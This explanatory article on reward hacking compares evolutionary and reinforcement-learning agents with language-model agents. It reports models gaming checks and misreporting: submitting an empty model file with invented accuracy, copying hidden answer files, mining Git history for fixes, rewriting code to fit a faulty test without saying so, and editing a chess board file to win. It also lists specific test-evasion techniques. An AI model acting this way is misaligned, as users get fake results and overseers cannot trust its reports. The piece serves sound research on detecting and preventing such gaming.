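# How language-model agents find exploits from prior knowledge, and how earlier agents found them by exploration

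## Finding an exploit by trial, by inspection and from prior knowledge

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that scores well on a measure while failing the task its designer intended. It can arise wherever a system searches for high scores and the score only approximates what people want. Examples go back at least to 1994, when Karl Sims bred simulated creatures for average speed over the ground. He hoped they would evolve limbs or snake-like motion, but they evolved tall, rigid bodies that scored well by falling over, as Lehman and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*.

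Sims's creatures started with no knowledge. Many later game-playing agents also began by acting at random, and some found a particular exploit only after hundreds of millions of episodes (complete attempts, from start to final score), as in a simulated game of hide-and-seek. Agents built on large language models, by contrast, are trained on a great deal of text and code before they attempt any particular task. They learn from it how files, test frameworks and permissions work, and they sometimes take a shortcut on the first attempt.

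In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more of it. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called its policy, which is now usually a neural network. Problems arise when the reward differs from the designer's goal. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that earns reward for reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cupboards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) writes the gap as Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y). Here x is the task, y is the agent's output, r\* is the true objective, which nobody can observe directly, and r̃ is the proxy reward used in training. In these terms, reward hacking is a shift of probability towards outputs that raise r̃ and lower r\*.

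Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs used GenProg, a tool that repairs code by mutating it and breeding from the versions that pass the most tests, on a faulty sorting program. Their tests checked whether the program's output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The test suite is the verifier, the program or model that decides whether a solution counts as correct. Its failure to check that the numbers were still there is a loophole, and returning the empty list is an exploit.

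Many programs that pass their tests can still be wrong. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018) compares two published counts of the bugs GenProg repaired. The count is 55 of 105 if a repair only has to pass the tests, and 2 of 105 if it must also be correct and acceptable to a developer, which is partly a matter of opinion. Language-model coding agents show a similar gap. In *SpecBench* (2026), every frontier agent mastered the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, and the difference grew by 28 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size. Some of that difference may come from ordinary bugs, since an agent can fail a hidden test without having exploited the visible ones.

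### Three routes to an exploit

GenProg reached the empty list by trial, varying the code with no model of what a test is and keeping the versions that scored well. In another experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, programs scored well if their output was close to a target stored in text files. After several generations, many perfect scores appeared at once. One program had deleted the target files, so the scoring function had nothing to compare against and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

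An agent that can open files can often find an exploit more quickly by inspection than by trial. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models multi-step tasks in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, with a command line and a Python interpreter. One task asked for a five-step machine-learning pipeline ending in a model file and a report of its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, read the script that checks submissions and inferred that it never loads the model file. It then submitted an empty file with invented but plausible figures. The submission passed every automated check, and only a recomputation on hidden data exposed it. Inspection can also reveal the answer itself. OpenAI's o3 listed a task directory, found a file of precomputed answers that the instructions never mentioned, and copied them in two tool calls,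 compared with about eight for doing the task honestly.

Recall of a known technique needs neither repeated failure nor a look at the scoring code. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, lists familiar ways to make a failing test suite pass: editing or deleting the tests, writing special cases for the inputs they use, and exiting early with a success status. Other techniques are more specialised. Git, a widely used system for tracking versions of source code, keeps old snapshots on disk after the branches that pointed to them have gone, until a clean-up command removes them. Builders of coding tasks often take a real repository and wind it back to the point before a known bug fix. If they skip the clean-up, the fix still lies in storage, and an agent that knows the right command can read it. (Gui counts it as honest work when a model remembers the fix itself from its training data. Recall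 here means recall of a method for getting at the answer.)

In practice, agents combine these methods. Opening a checking script is inspection, but agents need prior knowledge to recognise the script and to guess that an empty file will pass a check that the file exists. In Gui's records, models typically began with an honest attempt and searched the repository's history when that stalled. Some then searched Git's raw storage and, after that, the rest of the disk. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded runs, and those agents also did legitimate work before exploiting anything.

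A finished model may seem to recall an exploit that it learned by trial during training. Gui argues that models learned to search for fixes by training in environments that leaked them. Different models used similar command sequences, which fits that view. But Gui compared finished models and did not vary their training, so the experiment cannot show whether the models learned the habit from reward or from reading about Git.

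### The arithmetic of search

Suppose an exploit needs k correct actions in a row, and at each step the agent picks among A actions with equal probability. One attempt succeeds with probability p = (1/A)^k. If the attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/p = A^k attempts on average. With ten actions and six steps, that is one million attempts.

Prior knowledge raises the probability q of taking the correct action at each step. For an exploit that takes k steps, the chance p that one attempt succeeds becomes q^k. With k = 6, the average number of attempts needed falls to about 1,370 at q = 0.3 and about 2 at q = 0.9. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because the agent misses the exploit only if all n attempts fail.

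| Probability of each correct action | Probability that one attempt succeeds | Average attempts to first success | Chance of a success within 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (random) | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | about 3,000,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.00073 | about 1,370 | 52% | about 4,100 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | about 2 | over 99.9% | 4 |

Each step the agent has to guess greatly increases the number of attempts it needs. Suppose it gets each known step right with probability 0.9 and each guessed step with probability 0.1. A six-step exploit then takes 17 attempts on average if the agent must guess one step, and 152 if it must guess two. Reading one file takes one more action, but it may turn the only remaining guess into a known step, which cuts the average from 17 attempts to 2.

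The model leaves out partial rewards. If each of the six steps brought its own reward, and the agent could keep each step once it had found it, random choice would need about ten tries per step, or about 60 in total instead of a million. Games often reward exploits step by step like this. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent earned points for each target it hit and learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same three targets as they reappeared. Dharna and colleagues quote its average score as 20 percent higher than human players'. Software tests give less guidance. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) points out that a single test generally passes or fails, with no sign of partial correctness, although a suite of tests does distinguish a program that passes nine from one that passes three.

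The formula also leaves out learning between attempts, since it holds p fixed and training changes p. And it treats the choices within an attempt as independent, which poorly describes a system that either recalls a recipe or does not. Suppose a model recalls the whole recipe in one attempt out of three and then takes each step with probability 0.9, but never starts in the other two. The average probability of each correct action is still 0.3, but the first success now takes fewer than 6 attempts on average instead of 1,370. Correlation between attempts can instead make success take longer. A model that misreads a task in the same way every time can fail a thousand times in a row, where the formula gives it even odds of succeeding at least once.

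### Loophole, ability and disposition

An exploit succeeds only if a loophole exists, the agent can find it, and the agent is inclined to use it. Any one of these conditions can be missing when the other two are met.

Gui removed the loophole by stripping later versions from the repositories and blocking the network, then ran each coding model three times on 20 hard tasks from the Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM projects. Nearly every model still searched for an answer that was not there. The count may be somewhat high because it includes queries to the package manager pacman, and one task was to fix a pacman package, where such a query could be legitimate research. A search for orphaned snapshots in Git's storage is harder to explain as legitimate research. *BenchShield* also describes attempts that relied on a workspace feature that the verifier ignored.

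*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) reports a control run in which the judge would have accepted a whole class of wrong answers. The policy produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples, and no exploitation followed. The relevant quantity in training is therefore exposure, which is the policy's propensity (the probability that it produces the exploit in one attempt) times the chance that the exploit earns reward.

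Finished models differ most in their disposition to exploit. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification and five tests. One test contradicted the specification, so no correct solution could pass all five. For example, one specification required a palindrome checker to ignore punctuation, but a test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, cheated in 103 of 120 episodes by rewriting its solution to fit the bad test. Two Claude models from Anthropic cheated in none of 240 episodes. They reported the contradictory test in 238 of those episodes, so inability cannot explain why they didn't cheat.

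Ozer and Nti then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the agent that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable. Cheating fell to zero in 280 episodes across seven models. The original instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task is accepted when all tests pass, so some of what the study counts as cheating may have been a choice between conflicting instructions. That would not excuse failing to tell the user about the conflict, however, and the three models that cheated in the main experiment clearly explained it in only 27 percent of their cheating episodes.

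### Discovery in training and discovery under test

During training, one lucky attempt can change all the later ones. In GRPO, a common method for training language models, the model makes several attempts at the same problem, and training strengthens or weakens each attempt according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. GRPO therefore strengthens a success more when successes are rarer in the group. If one attempt in 16 succeeds and the rest fail equally, the success is 3.9 standard deviations above the average, compared with 7.9 for one success in a group of 64.

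Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied small Qwen models training on programming problems with known loopholes. Among solutions that passed only the visible examples, hard-coded answers were at first much rarer than ordinary wrong programs, but they came to dominate. More attempts per problem could make this happen sooner. A higher rate of exploitation before training did not reliably speed it up, so counting exploits in the untrained model is not enough to predict when hard-coded answers will dominate. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates how soon training finds a flaw from how fast the behaviour then spreads.

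Reward does not change a finished model during a test. Its weights stay fixed, and whatever it learns from an error message is lost when the run ends. A test therefore samples the propensity the model acquired in training, and it usually does so with few attempts. If a model never cheats in 120 independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 2.5 percent, since a model with that rate would get through 120 attempts without cheating about one time in twenty. Training involves far more attempts. The 325 runs that Deng and colleagues collected contain over 19.3 million, or about 59,000 per run. An exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 per attempt has a 1 percent chance of appearing in a test of 100 attempts, but it is almost certain to appear in 59,000, even before reward has raised its frequency.

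### Timing, predictability and patchability

Timing is the number of attempts before the first exploit, counted in episodes for an agent in training and in separate runs for a finished model. Onset is the training step at which an exploit passes a stated frequency, and studies set that frequency differently. Deng and colleagues set it at half of all attempts, whereas *Which Loopholes Get Found?* requires a rise of five percentage points at two consecutive evaluations, so their onset figures are not directly comparable.

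An exploit is predictable if someone could have named it beforehand. Lehman and colleagues warn that hindsight bias makes past surprises look obvious, so the best evidence is a prediction recorded before the run, and the next best is an earlier description of the same technique. By that standard, special-casing a visible test is predictable, but the result of one earlier experiment was not. Dharna and colleagues recount how Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, and got a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

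Reward hacking is patchable if closing the loophole ends the behaviour rather than moving it elsewhere. A patch is a change to the environment, the verifier or the instructions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that any report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists after such a change, how many independent runs were made, and what opportunity the agent had to inspect the scoring code. Sometimes a patch is enough. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for new screens, so it stood watching animated flowers and water; raising the novelty threshold got it to explore. In Thaman's benchmark, o3 solved the log-file task honestly once it could no longer access the folder of precomputed answers.

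Other patches replace one exploit with another. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and measured the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He changed the measure to the height reached by the block that had started lowest, and evolution produced a creature with a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung its foot into the air. In Gui's clean repositories, the patch worked but the exploit attempts continued. Repair also takes time, and Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 Anthropic post which observed that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace the ability to filter or fix them.

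## Hide-and-seek and gridworlds: the same simulators with untrained and pretrained agents

Researchers have tested both untrained and pretrained agents in two simulated worlds, a game of hide-and-seek and a set of small grid puzzles. Agents that started from random weights played hide-and-seek in 2019, and a language model played it in 2026. Leike and colleagues built the grid puzzles in 2017 for reinforcement-learning agents, and language models have since attempted them. The comparison is loose because the rules, inputs and measures changed along with the agents, but the two kinds of agent faced nearly the same tasks.

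### Hide-and-seek from random weights

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues set one to three hiders against one to three seekers in a simulated arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Each episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 40 percent, the seekers could not move and nobody earned reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders earned 1 while all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite reward. Agents could move, grab a nearby object and lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. No agent earned anything for touching a box or a ramp. All the agents shared one neural network and learned by self-play, so each team always faced opponents of about its own strength.

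At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them, making a shelter the seekers could not enter. After another 75 million episodes, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After 10 million more, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there while the seekers were still frozen.

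Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end at that point, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers discovered what the team called box surfing. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp, steps onto the box and grabs it. When the seeker then moves as usual, the box moves with it, so the seeker rides the box to the shelter and jumps in.

The flaw is that the simulator lets an agent move by applying a force to its own body without pushing against anything, so it can move even when it isn't on the ground. Grabbing a box binds the agent to it, so the force moves both. A person standing on a crate couldn't slide it across a room by holding on to it and trying to walk, because their feet would push against the crate itself. The hiders eventually learned to lock every box before building their shelter, but their reward kept falling, probably because teams of one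 or two often ran out of time to lock them all.

Box surfing appeared about 270 million episodes after ramp defence. Before the hiders defended the ramps, the exploit had little use, because a seeker could carry a loose ramp to the shelter. Once the ramps were out of reach, a seeker still had to complete the whole box-surfing sequence before it gained anything, so there were no rewards for individual steps to shorten the search. Similarly, Baker and colleagues suggest that their agents needed an enormous amount of experience because the reward was not directly aligned with the resulting behaviour.

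These episode counts depend heavily on the training setup. With the default settings, the agents took 132.3 million episodes and 34 hours to reach ramp defence, somewhat more than the 110 million total from the stage-by-stage figures. Halving the batch size (the amount of experience used in each network update) from 64,000 to 32,000 made training take longer but barely changed the number of episodes needed. At 16,000 and 8,000, training never converged. Baker and colleagues also varied the critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training. By default, its input covers the whole arena, including objects out of the agents' sight. When they limited that input to what an agent could see, training with the same computing budget never got past ramp use.

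The arena's layout also affected which stages appeared. Agents reached all six stages, including box surfing, in each of the three versions with randomly placed walls. Without walls, agents in teams of varying size reached four stages, and agents playing one against one reached only two. Baker and colleagues describe no change to the movement rule between these versions, so the flaw presumably existed in all of them. Testing only the arena without walls, or only a run with small batches, would not have revealed it.

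According to Quanta Magazine, the researchers had predicted hiding, chasing and fort-building, but not box surfing. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of the agents' strategies. In principle, anyone who read the movement code could have asked what happens when an agent grabs the box it is standing on, but there are many such questions to ask about a physics engine, and few of the answers matter.

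In a variant of the game, seekers earned reward for collecting food and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders used the preparation phase to push the frozen seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This again surprised the researchers, who had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Whether this counts as gaming is debatable, since the food was safe and the rules allowed it.

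The team had also penalised hiders for going too near the outer wall, to keep them in the area with the food. The penalty delayed the trick but did not prevent it. Hiders took about 35 billion samples of experience to learn it with no penalty, 70 billion when the penalty began after the preparation phase, and 140 billion when it applied throughout. In the last case, they stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers towards the corner.

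### Patches and new exploits in simulators

Some hide-and-seek exploits appeared before the published stages. Dharna and colleagues recount that the first versions of the arena had no boundary. Hiders used their head start to grab a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers, and they always won. The team then walled in the play area and added a penalty for leaving it. In the published version, agents lose 10 points for going too far outside an 18-metre square.

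That patch stopped the endless running, but the agents then found flaws in the physics. The seekers learned box surfing, and the hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at the right angle to force it through the wall, where no seeker could reach it. The ramp exploit made use of the same boundary that had stopped the running. Baker and colleagues did not patch box surfing in the published environment, where the hiders countered it by locking the boxes. They left the design of environments without such flaws to future work.

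A similar sequence occurred with the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a StarCraft II benchmark in which a separate agent controls each unit in a small battle. The benchmark rewarded damage to an enemy's health or shields, but units of one race, the Protoss, regenerate their shields. The agents learned to leave damaged enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

In experiments without that extra reward, the agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over and fought the battle competently. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the rising reward had looked like ordinary progress until the team watched what the agents were doing. The designers then changed the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

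Some exploits depend on errors that exist in only one simulator. Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent inside a learned model of the video game Doom, in which neural networks predict what happens next. The agent found a way of moving that sometimes kept the monsters from ever firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. These tricks do not work in the real game. The agent had steered the networks into situations unlike their training data, where their predictions were wrong.

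Another agent, trained in 2018 to play the Atari game Q\*bert, found a bug in the game that was apparently unknown to people. Its training method, evolution strategies, tries random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that score best. Exploration can uncover flaws that nobody has written about, which an agent cannot find by recall alone.

### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained model

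Chi, Miao and colleagues (2026) returned to hide-and-seek in *AgentGarten*, using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In their version, one hider prepares the scene before one seeker takes its turn. Neither receives object coordinates. Each sees first-person images that a neural network generates from the simulator's geometry. To move around or handle objects, each agent writes short Python programs.

The hider and the seeker learned by keeping notes in separate playbooks, which were empty at the start. After every round of five games, each agent reviewed its own programs and images, worked out what had gone wrong, and added short files to its playbook, some of them containing code. It read the playbook in the next round.

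Hiders used panels to build a shelter by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (within 50 games). Even a seeker that knew what a ramp was for could misplace it. In one game, a seeker jumped from its ramp and fell short, then moved the ramp closer and tried again.

In their abstract, Chi and colleagues contrast 4 rounds with millions and call the difference a substantial gain in learning efficiency, but in the body they warn that the numbers do not give a direct ratio of sample efficiency. The 2019 agents had to learn physics and coordination from scratch, whereas GPT-6 Astra already knew about objects, tools and geometry.

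There are other reasons not to divide one number by the other. The count of games doesn't include what the model learned in pretraining, which may have included descriptions of the 2019 experiment, with its forts and ramps. The game in *AgentGarten* was also simpler, with one player on each side and separate turns. Baker and colleagues averaged three training runs and tracked behaviour with statistics such as how far agents moved boxes, so their figures show roughly when a strategy became regular, while the rounds in *AgentGarten* come from one recorded run and mark when a strategy had appeared. In the 2019 experiment, a comparable strategy could have first appeared well before 25 million episodes.

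The passages on this run describe tool use but no simulator bugs, though fifty games are too few to conclude that a pretrained agent would not find any. The result still fits the idea that prior knowledge mainly speeds up the discovery of strategies that people already know, such as building barricades and using ramps. Before 2019, few people would have known that an agent in this simulator could ride a box by grabbing it. GPT-6 Astra might recall that trick if its training data described it, but the run does not test this.

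Chi and colleagues also anticipated some exploits. They ran the same procedure in four other worlds, and in three of them the instructions tell the agents that repeating an achievement will not earn more points, as it did in CoastRunners. Two cars crossing a one-lane bridge gain nothing by visiting their goals again, nor do dogs by penning the same sheep twice or a wheel loader by repeatedly putting a rock back in place. Results were better in the fourth round than in the first in all four worlds, but each round was a single episode and progress was uneven. The wheel loader scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100 in the four rounds.

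### Gridworlds without a stated goal

The AI Safety Gridworlds are nine small environments in which an agent moves from square to square. Each has an observed reward, which a reinforcement-learning agent receives in training, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. The two rewards differ in the five specification environments but are the same in the four robustness environments, which test whether an agent copes with changed or hostile conditions.

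In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models the environments as grids of text symbols. They told the model in the prompt that it was the symbol A and could move up, down, left or right. They showed it the current grid and the last four observations and actions, but not the goal, the reward or the safety rules. They withheld these because a model may have read about the gridworlds and could merely imitate a known safe answer. The model also could not inspect the scoring, as it might in a game with a file system attached.

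Çağatan and Zhao ran four models for 100 episodes per environment, with at most 50 moves in each episode. The averages for two of the models were:

| Environment | What the hidden reward measures | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | Avoiding a forbidden shortcut, watched or not | 28.09 | 13.39 | 25.80 | 12.30 |
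| Tomato Watering | Tomatoes actually watered | 13.26 | 3.41 | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Sokoban | Reaching the goal without irreversible side effects | 41.18 | 34.78 | 32.32 | 22.82 |
| Boat Race | Progress around the track | 9.43 | 12.66 | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| Safe Interruptibility | Not resisting the off-switch | −33.36 | −17.77 | −1.64 | 41.27 |

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that specification gaming emerges zero-shot, meaning without any training in these environments. In three of the five environments, both models in the table score higher on the observed reward than on the hidden one, and the gap is widest in Absent Supervisor.

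Boat Race produced the clearest example of what looks like an exploit. The track is a circuit with arrow tiles. The agent earns reward for entering an arrow tile in the right direction, but the designers want it to complete laps. After step 36 of the episode that Çağatan and Zhao illustrate, GPT-5-mini repeatedly steps onto and off one arrow tile and gets no further. It writes in its reasoning that it has been going back and forth, but it carries on. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps.

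### Exploits or misunderstandings

The prompts do not include any reward. A model might guess from the layout what earns points, but it cannot check. Only the experimenters see the "observed" reward, so a high value does not show that the model was pursuing it.

The Absent Supervisor results look more like ignorance than exploitation. A shortcut crosses a square that the agent is supposed to avoid. Crossing that square always reduces the hidden reward, but it reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. A model exploiting the supervisor's absence would avoid the square when watched and cross it otherwise. All four models preferred the shortcut in both situations, as would an agent that did not know the square was forbidden. Such an agent would also produce a gap between the two rewards. The preference for the shortcut even under supervision also explains why GPT-5-mini averaged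 only 28.09 on the observed reward, when the estimated maximum is about 40.

Tomato Watering is more ambiguous. Using a bucket makes every tomato look watered, and Çağatan and Zhao say the gap for the two GPT models is consistent with exploiting this. But GPT-5-mini's observed reward was about a quarter of the estimated maximum of 55, so it used the trick at most part of the time. A model that moved onto the bucket by chance could produce a similar gap.

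In Boat Race, all four models scored lower on the observed reward than on the hidden one, the opposite of what gaming would produce. The model that completed laps also had the highest observed reward, 24.07 against 9.43 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini's loop used a real flaw in the reward but was an ineffective way to score points. More reasoning effort raised GPT-5-mini's hidden reward only to 21.2, so the problem was not simply a lack of computation.

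Misunderstanding can also make a model look safe. Qwen3-235B-Thinking looked safe in Safe Interruptibility because it mistook the off-switch tile, marked I, for an item to collect. It walked into the tile, and when the environment shut it down, it concluded that the item "must have been picked up". Some failures in the robustness environments were also simply mistakes about position. GPT-5-mini once reasoned that it was below a clear gap when it was below a lava tile, so it moved up and ended the episode with a reward of −55.

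Çağatan and Zhao considered whether ambiguous prompts explained their results. When they told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race, its hidden reward rose from −9.06 to 21.96, still far below the 48.42 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved without being told. They conclude that the prompt was not the main cause, since a capable model can infer the task from the grid. They also found that models generally identified the symbols correctly, such as L for lava.

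Their test supports a weaker conclusion. Adding one instruction closed more than half of the gap between the two models, so ambiguity mattered substantially. The rest of the gap could reflect a difference in the models' abilities. Qwen3-235B-Instruct also wasn't gaming the reward to begin with, since its observed reward was −19.94. A better test would be to state the goal to GPT-5-mini, the model that fell into the loop, and see whether the loop persisted.

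### Reward training and early lock-in

The evidence for exploitation is much stronger once training rewards the behaviour. Çağatan and Zhao used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the minimum, without the kind of gap between observed and hidden reward that appeared later. In Boat Race, training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's observed reward from about −24 to about 22, but its hidden reward only from about −23 to near 0. The model had learned to step repeatedly on and off a single arrow tile, as had the other three.

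Exploitation appeared after far less experience than in hide-and-seek, though in a much simpler world. The training batch size was 16, with four attempts per group. If that means 16 starting positions, 100 training steps used 6,400 episodes. Çağatan and Zhao report the loop in 14-billion-parameter models, from runs that had passed 100 steps but not fully converged. They did not train an agent from random weights, so we cannot tell from their experiment how much of the speed came from prior knowledge and how much from the small grid.

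The gap widened because the observed reward rose faster than the hidden one. In Çağatan and Zhao's figures for the larger models, hidden performance rises from a very low start, although they write that training fails to improve it and can make it worse. In Absent Supervisor, two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model went from a hidden reward of −56 to about 10, with an observed reward of about 25, and the third stalled. The 14-billion-parameter model reached about 25 hidden and 40 observed.

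The last pair of numbers may show a genuine exploit. The observed reward of 40 is about the estimated maximum, which an agent could hardly reach if it kept being penalized for crossing the forbidden square under supervision. The hidden reward was still 15 points lower, so the model must often have crossed the square when the supervisor was away. It had apparently learned to tell the two situations apart, which the finished models in the zero-shot test did not do. This is an inference from averages, and counting the crossings with and without the supervisor would confirm or refute it.

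Çağatan and Zhao attribute the failures to exploration. In their view, the model's initial competence lets it read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it settles on a shortcut before it has tried the safe route. An untrained agent moves at random and may come across both. The models' competence was limited before training. They could produce valid moves and make some sense of the grid, but they scored near the floor on the tasks.

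GRPO makes it hard for the model to leave such a strategy, especially with only four attempts per group. If all four follow the same loop and earn the same reward, comparing them provides no training signal. A full lap can affect training only if the model happens to complete one.

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. A prompt that encouraged the model to visit unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the shortcut in Absent Supervisor but did not prevent it. Showing the model ten past steps instead of two made no difference there. A small bonus for less predictable output left the exploits in place, and one ten times larger made the output incoherent. A method that gives credit to individual steps rather than whole episodes did not help in Absent Supervisor or in Island Navigation, a robustness environment. They did not report this test for Boat Race, although they had named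 coarse credit as one of the problems there.

More exploration could not have solved Absent Supervisor, because the fault is in the reward. When the supervisor is away, the shortcut earns more observed reward than the safe route, so a model that tried both would still learn to prefer the shortcut. More exploration could help in Boat Race, but possibly only a little. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about 24 in observed reward by completing laps, and the trained models earned about 22 from the loop. If those figures are typical, a model that discovered laps would gain very little by switching to them.

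Early lock-in can happen without a gap between the two rewards, as it did in Island Navigation. The smaller models treated water as the goal, perhaps because entering either ends the episode. The agent loses a point for each step, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering, and training reinforced the mistake. One run of the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the real goal, but other runs at that size did not do so reliably.

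The hide-and-seek agents also kept using whatever worked first, but their opponents kept making it fail. Shelters stopped working when seekers learned to use ramps, and ramps stopped working when hiders locked them away. Both sides therefore had to keep searching for new strategies, and after hundreds of millions of episodes they found a flaw in the physics. Boat Race has no opponent, and the same arrow tile gives the same reward however often the agent returns to it.

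## Chess and text games with file access: how soon the first exploit comes

The language models in the gridworlds could only move around the board. A model that plays a game with access to files can also read the program that runs the game, look for a stored answer or change the position. Researchers can measure how soon it first finds an exploit by counting games or actions within a single run, as well as by counting separate runs.

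### Palisade's chess experiment

Early in 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, had language models play chess against Stockfish, an engine much stronger than any human (Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish, *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*). The models played Black and had almost no chance of winning honestly. According to Fortune (2025), they entered their moves through a shell, a command line that also lets a user read and change files.

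Palisade tested seven models, with hundreds of trials for each. TIME reports that OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its trials and DeepSeek R1 in 11 percent, without any hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers nudged them. Two newer OpenAI models, o1 and o3-mini, did not cheat. Only o1-preview succeeded, in 6 percent of its trials, so about one in six of its attempts to cheat worked.

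In one game that it was losing, o1-preview wrote in its scratchpad that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then edited the file that stored the board to give itself a dominant position, and its opponent resigned. Fortune reports that in other games, models used Stockfish to choose their moves or overwrote the game's scripts.

To edit the board, o1-preview had to know that programs often keep their state in text files and may reread those files before the next move. It also had to know the usual notation for a chess position, which has one letter for each piece, capitals for White and lower case for Black, so changing a character or two can remove a queen. A model can learn this from websites about chess and programming. It could not know in advance where this game kept its file or whether the game would accept an edited position, so it had to find the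 file and try an edit. An untrained agent would have to type the command by chance, and with 95 printable characters to choose from, a particular 20-character command takes about 4 × 10^39 attempts on average.

A model that tries to cheat in 37 percent of games makes its first attempt within three games on average, and one that tries in 11 percent takes about nine. A first success takes o1-preview about 17 games. But the rates changed over time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview model manipulates game files to force a win against Stockfish* describes five preliminary runs, and o1-preview cheated in all of them. A model with a true rate of 37 percent would do that less than one time in a hundred. Palisade's researchers told TIME that the rates later fell, possibly because OpenAI had tightened the model's safeguards, so they left early results out of the study.

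### The effect of the wording

In the preliminary prompt, o1-preview's task was to win against a powerful chess engine. According to The Decoder, the researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to make it edit files. Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected to calling this cheating. López quotes his argument in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess* that the model had solved its task with the moves available to it, which included rewriting the board. López adds that a more plausible explanation is that nobody had properly told the models to keep to legal chess moves.

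Editing the board defeats the purpose of a chess test, and it counts as specification gaming even if the model has no bad intentions. Bergstrom's objection matters more for interpreting the 37 percent, which could reflect a willingness to break rules or a guess about rules that nobody stated. The scratchpad note shows that o1-preview had at least distinguished winning from winning fairly, but it is only one note from one game.

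*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that Palisade's definition of a hack also covered moves that were merely unexpected, because an agent might make one to confuse the engine. If the 37 percent includes such moves, the rate of actual tampering was lower. The 6 percent success rate is less open to this doubt, since an odd move is unlikely to beat Stockfish. *Lessons from a Chimp* also says that research of this kind often lacks a control condition.

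*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated a newer chess test by Goodhart Labs, in which the agent can reach a chess engine through a local connection and cheats by having it search for a move. The original prompt described the test as measuring the ability to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms". *CheatBench* replaced that sentence with one about chess ability "with other players" and changed nothing else. The share of episodes in which GPT-6 Astra consulted the engine fell from 90 percent to 15 percent, and Claude Fable 5.1's share fell from 30 percent to zero. Each figure comes from 20 episodes, so Fable's true rate under the new wording could still be as high as 14 percent.

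The opponent was Stockfish in both versions, so the games were no easier. This supports the critics, because much of the engine use depended on how the agents understood the task. However, the replacement sentence changed two things at once. It dropped the demand for an impossible win and suggested a contest between players, in which engine help is more clearly out of place.

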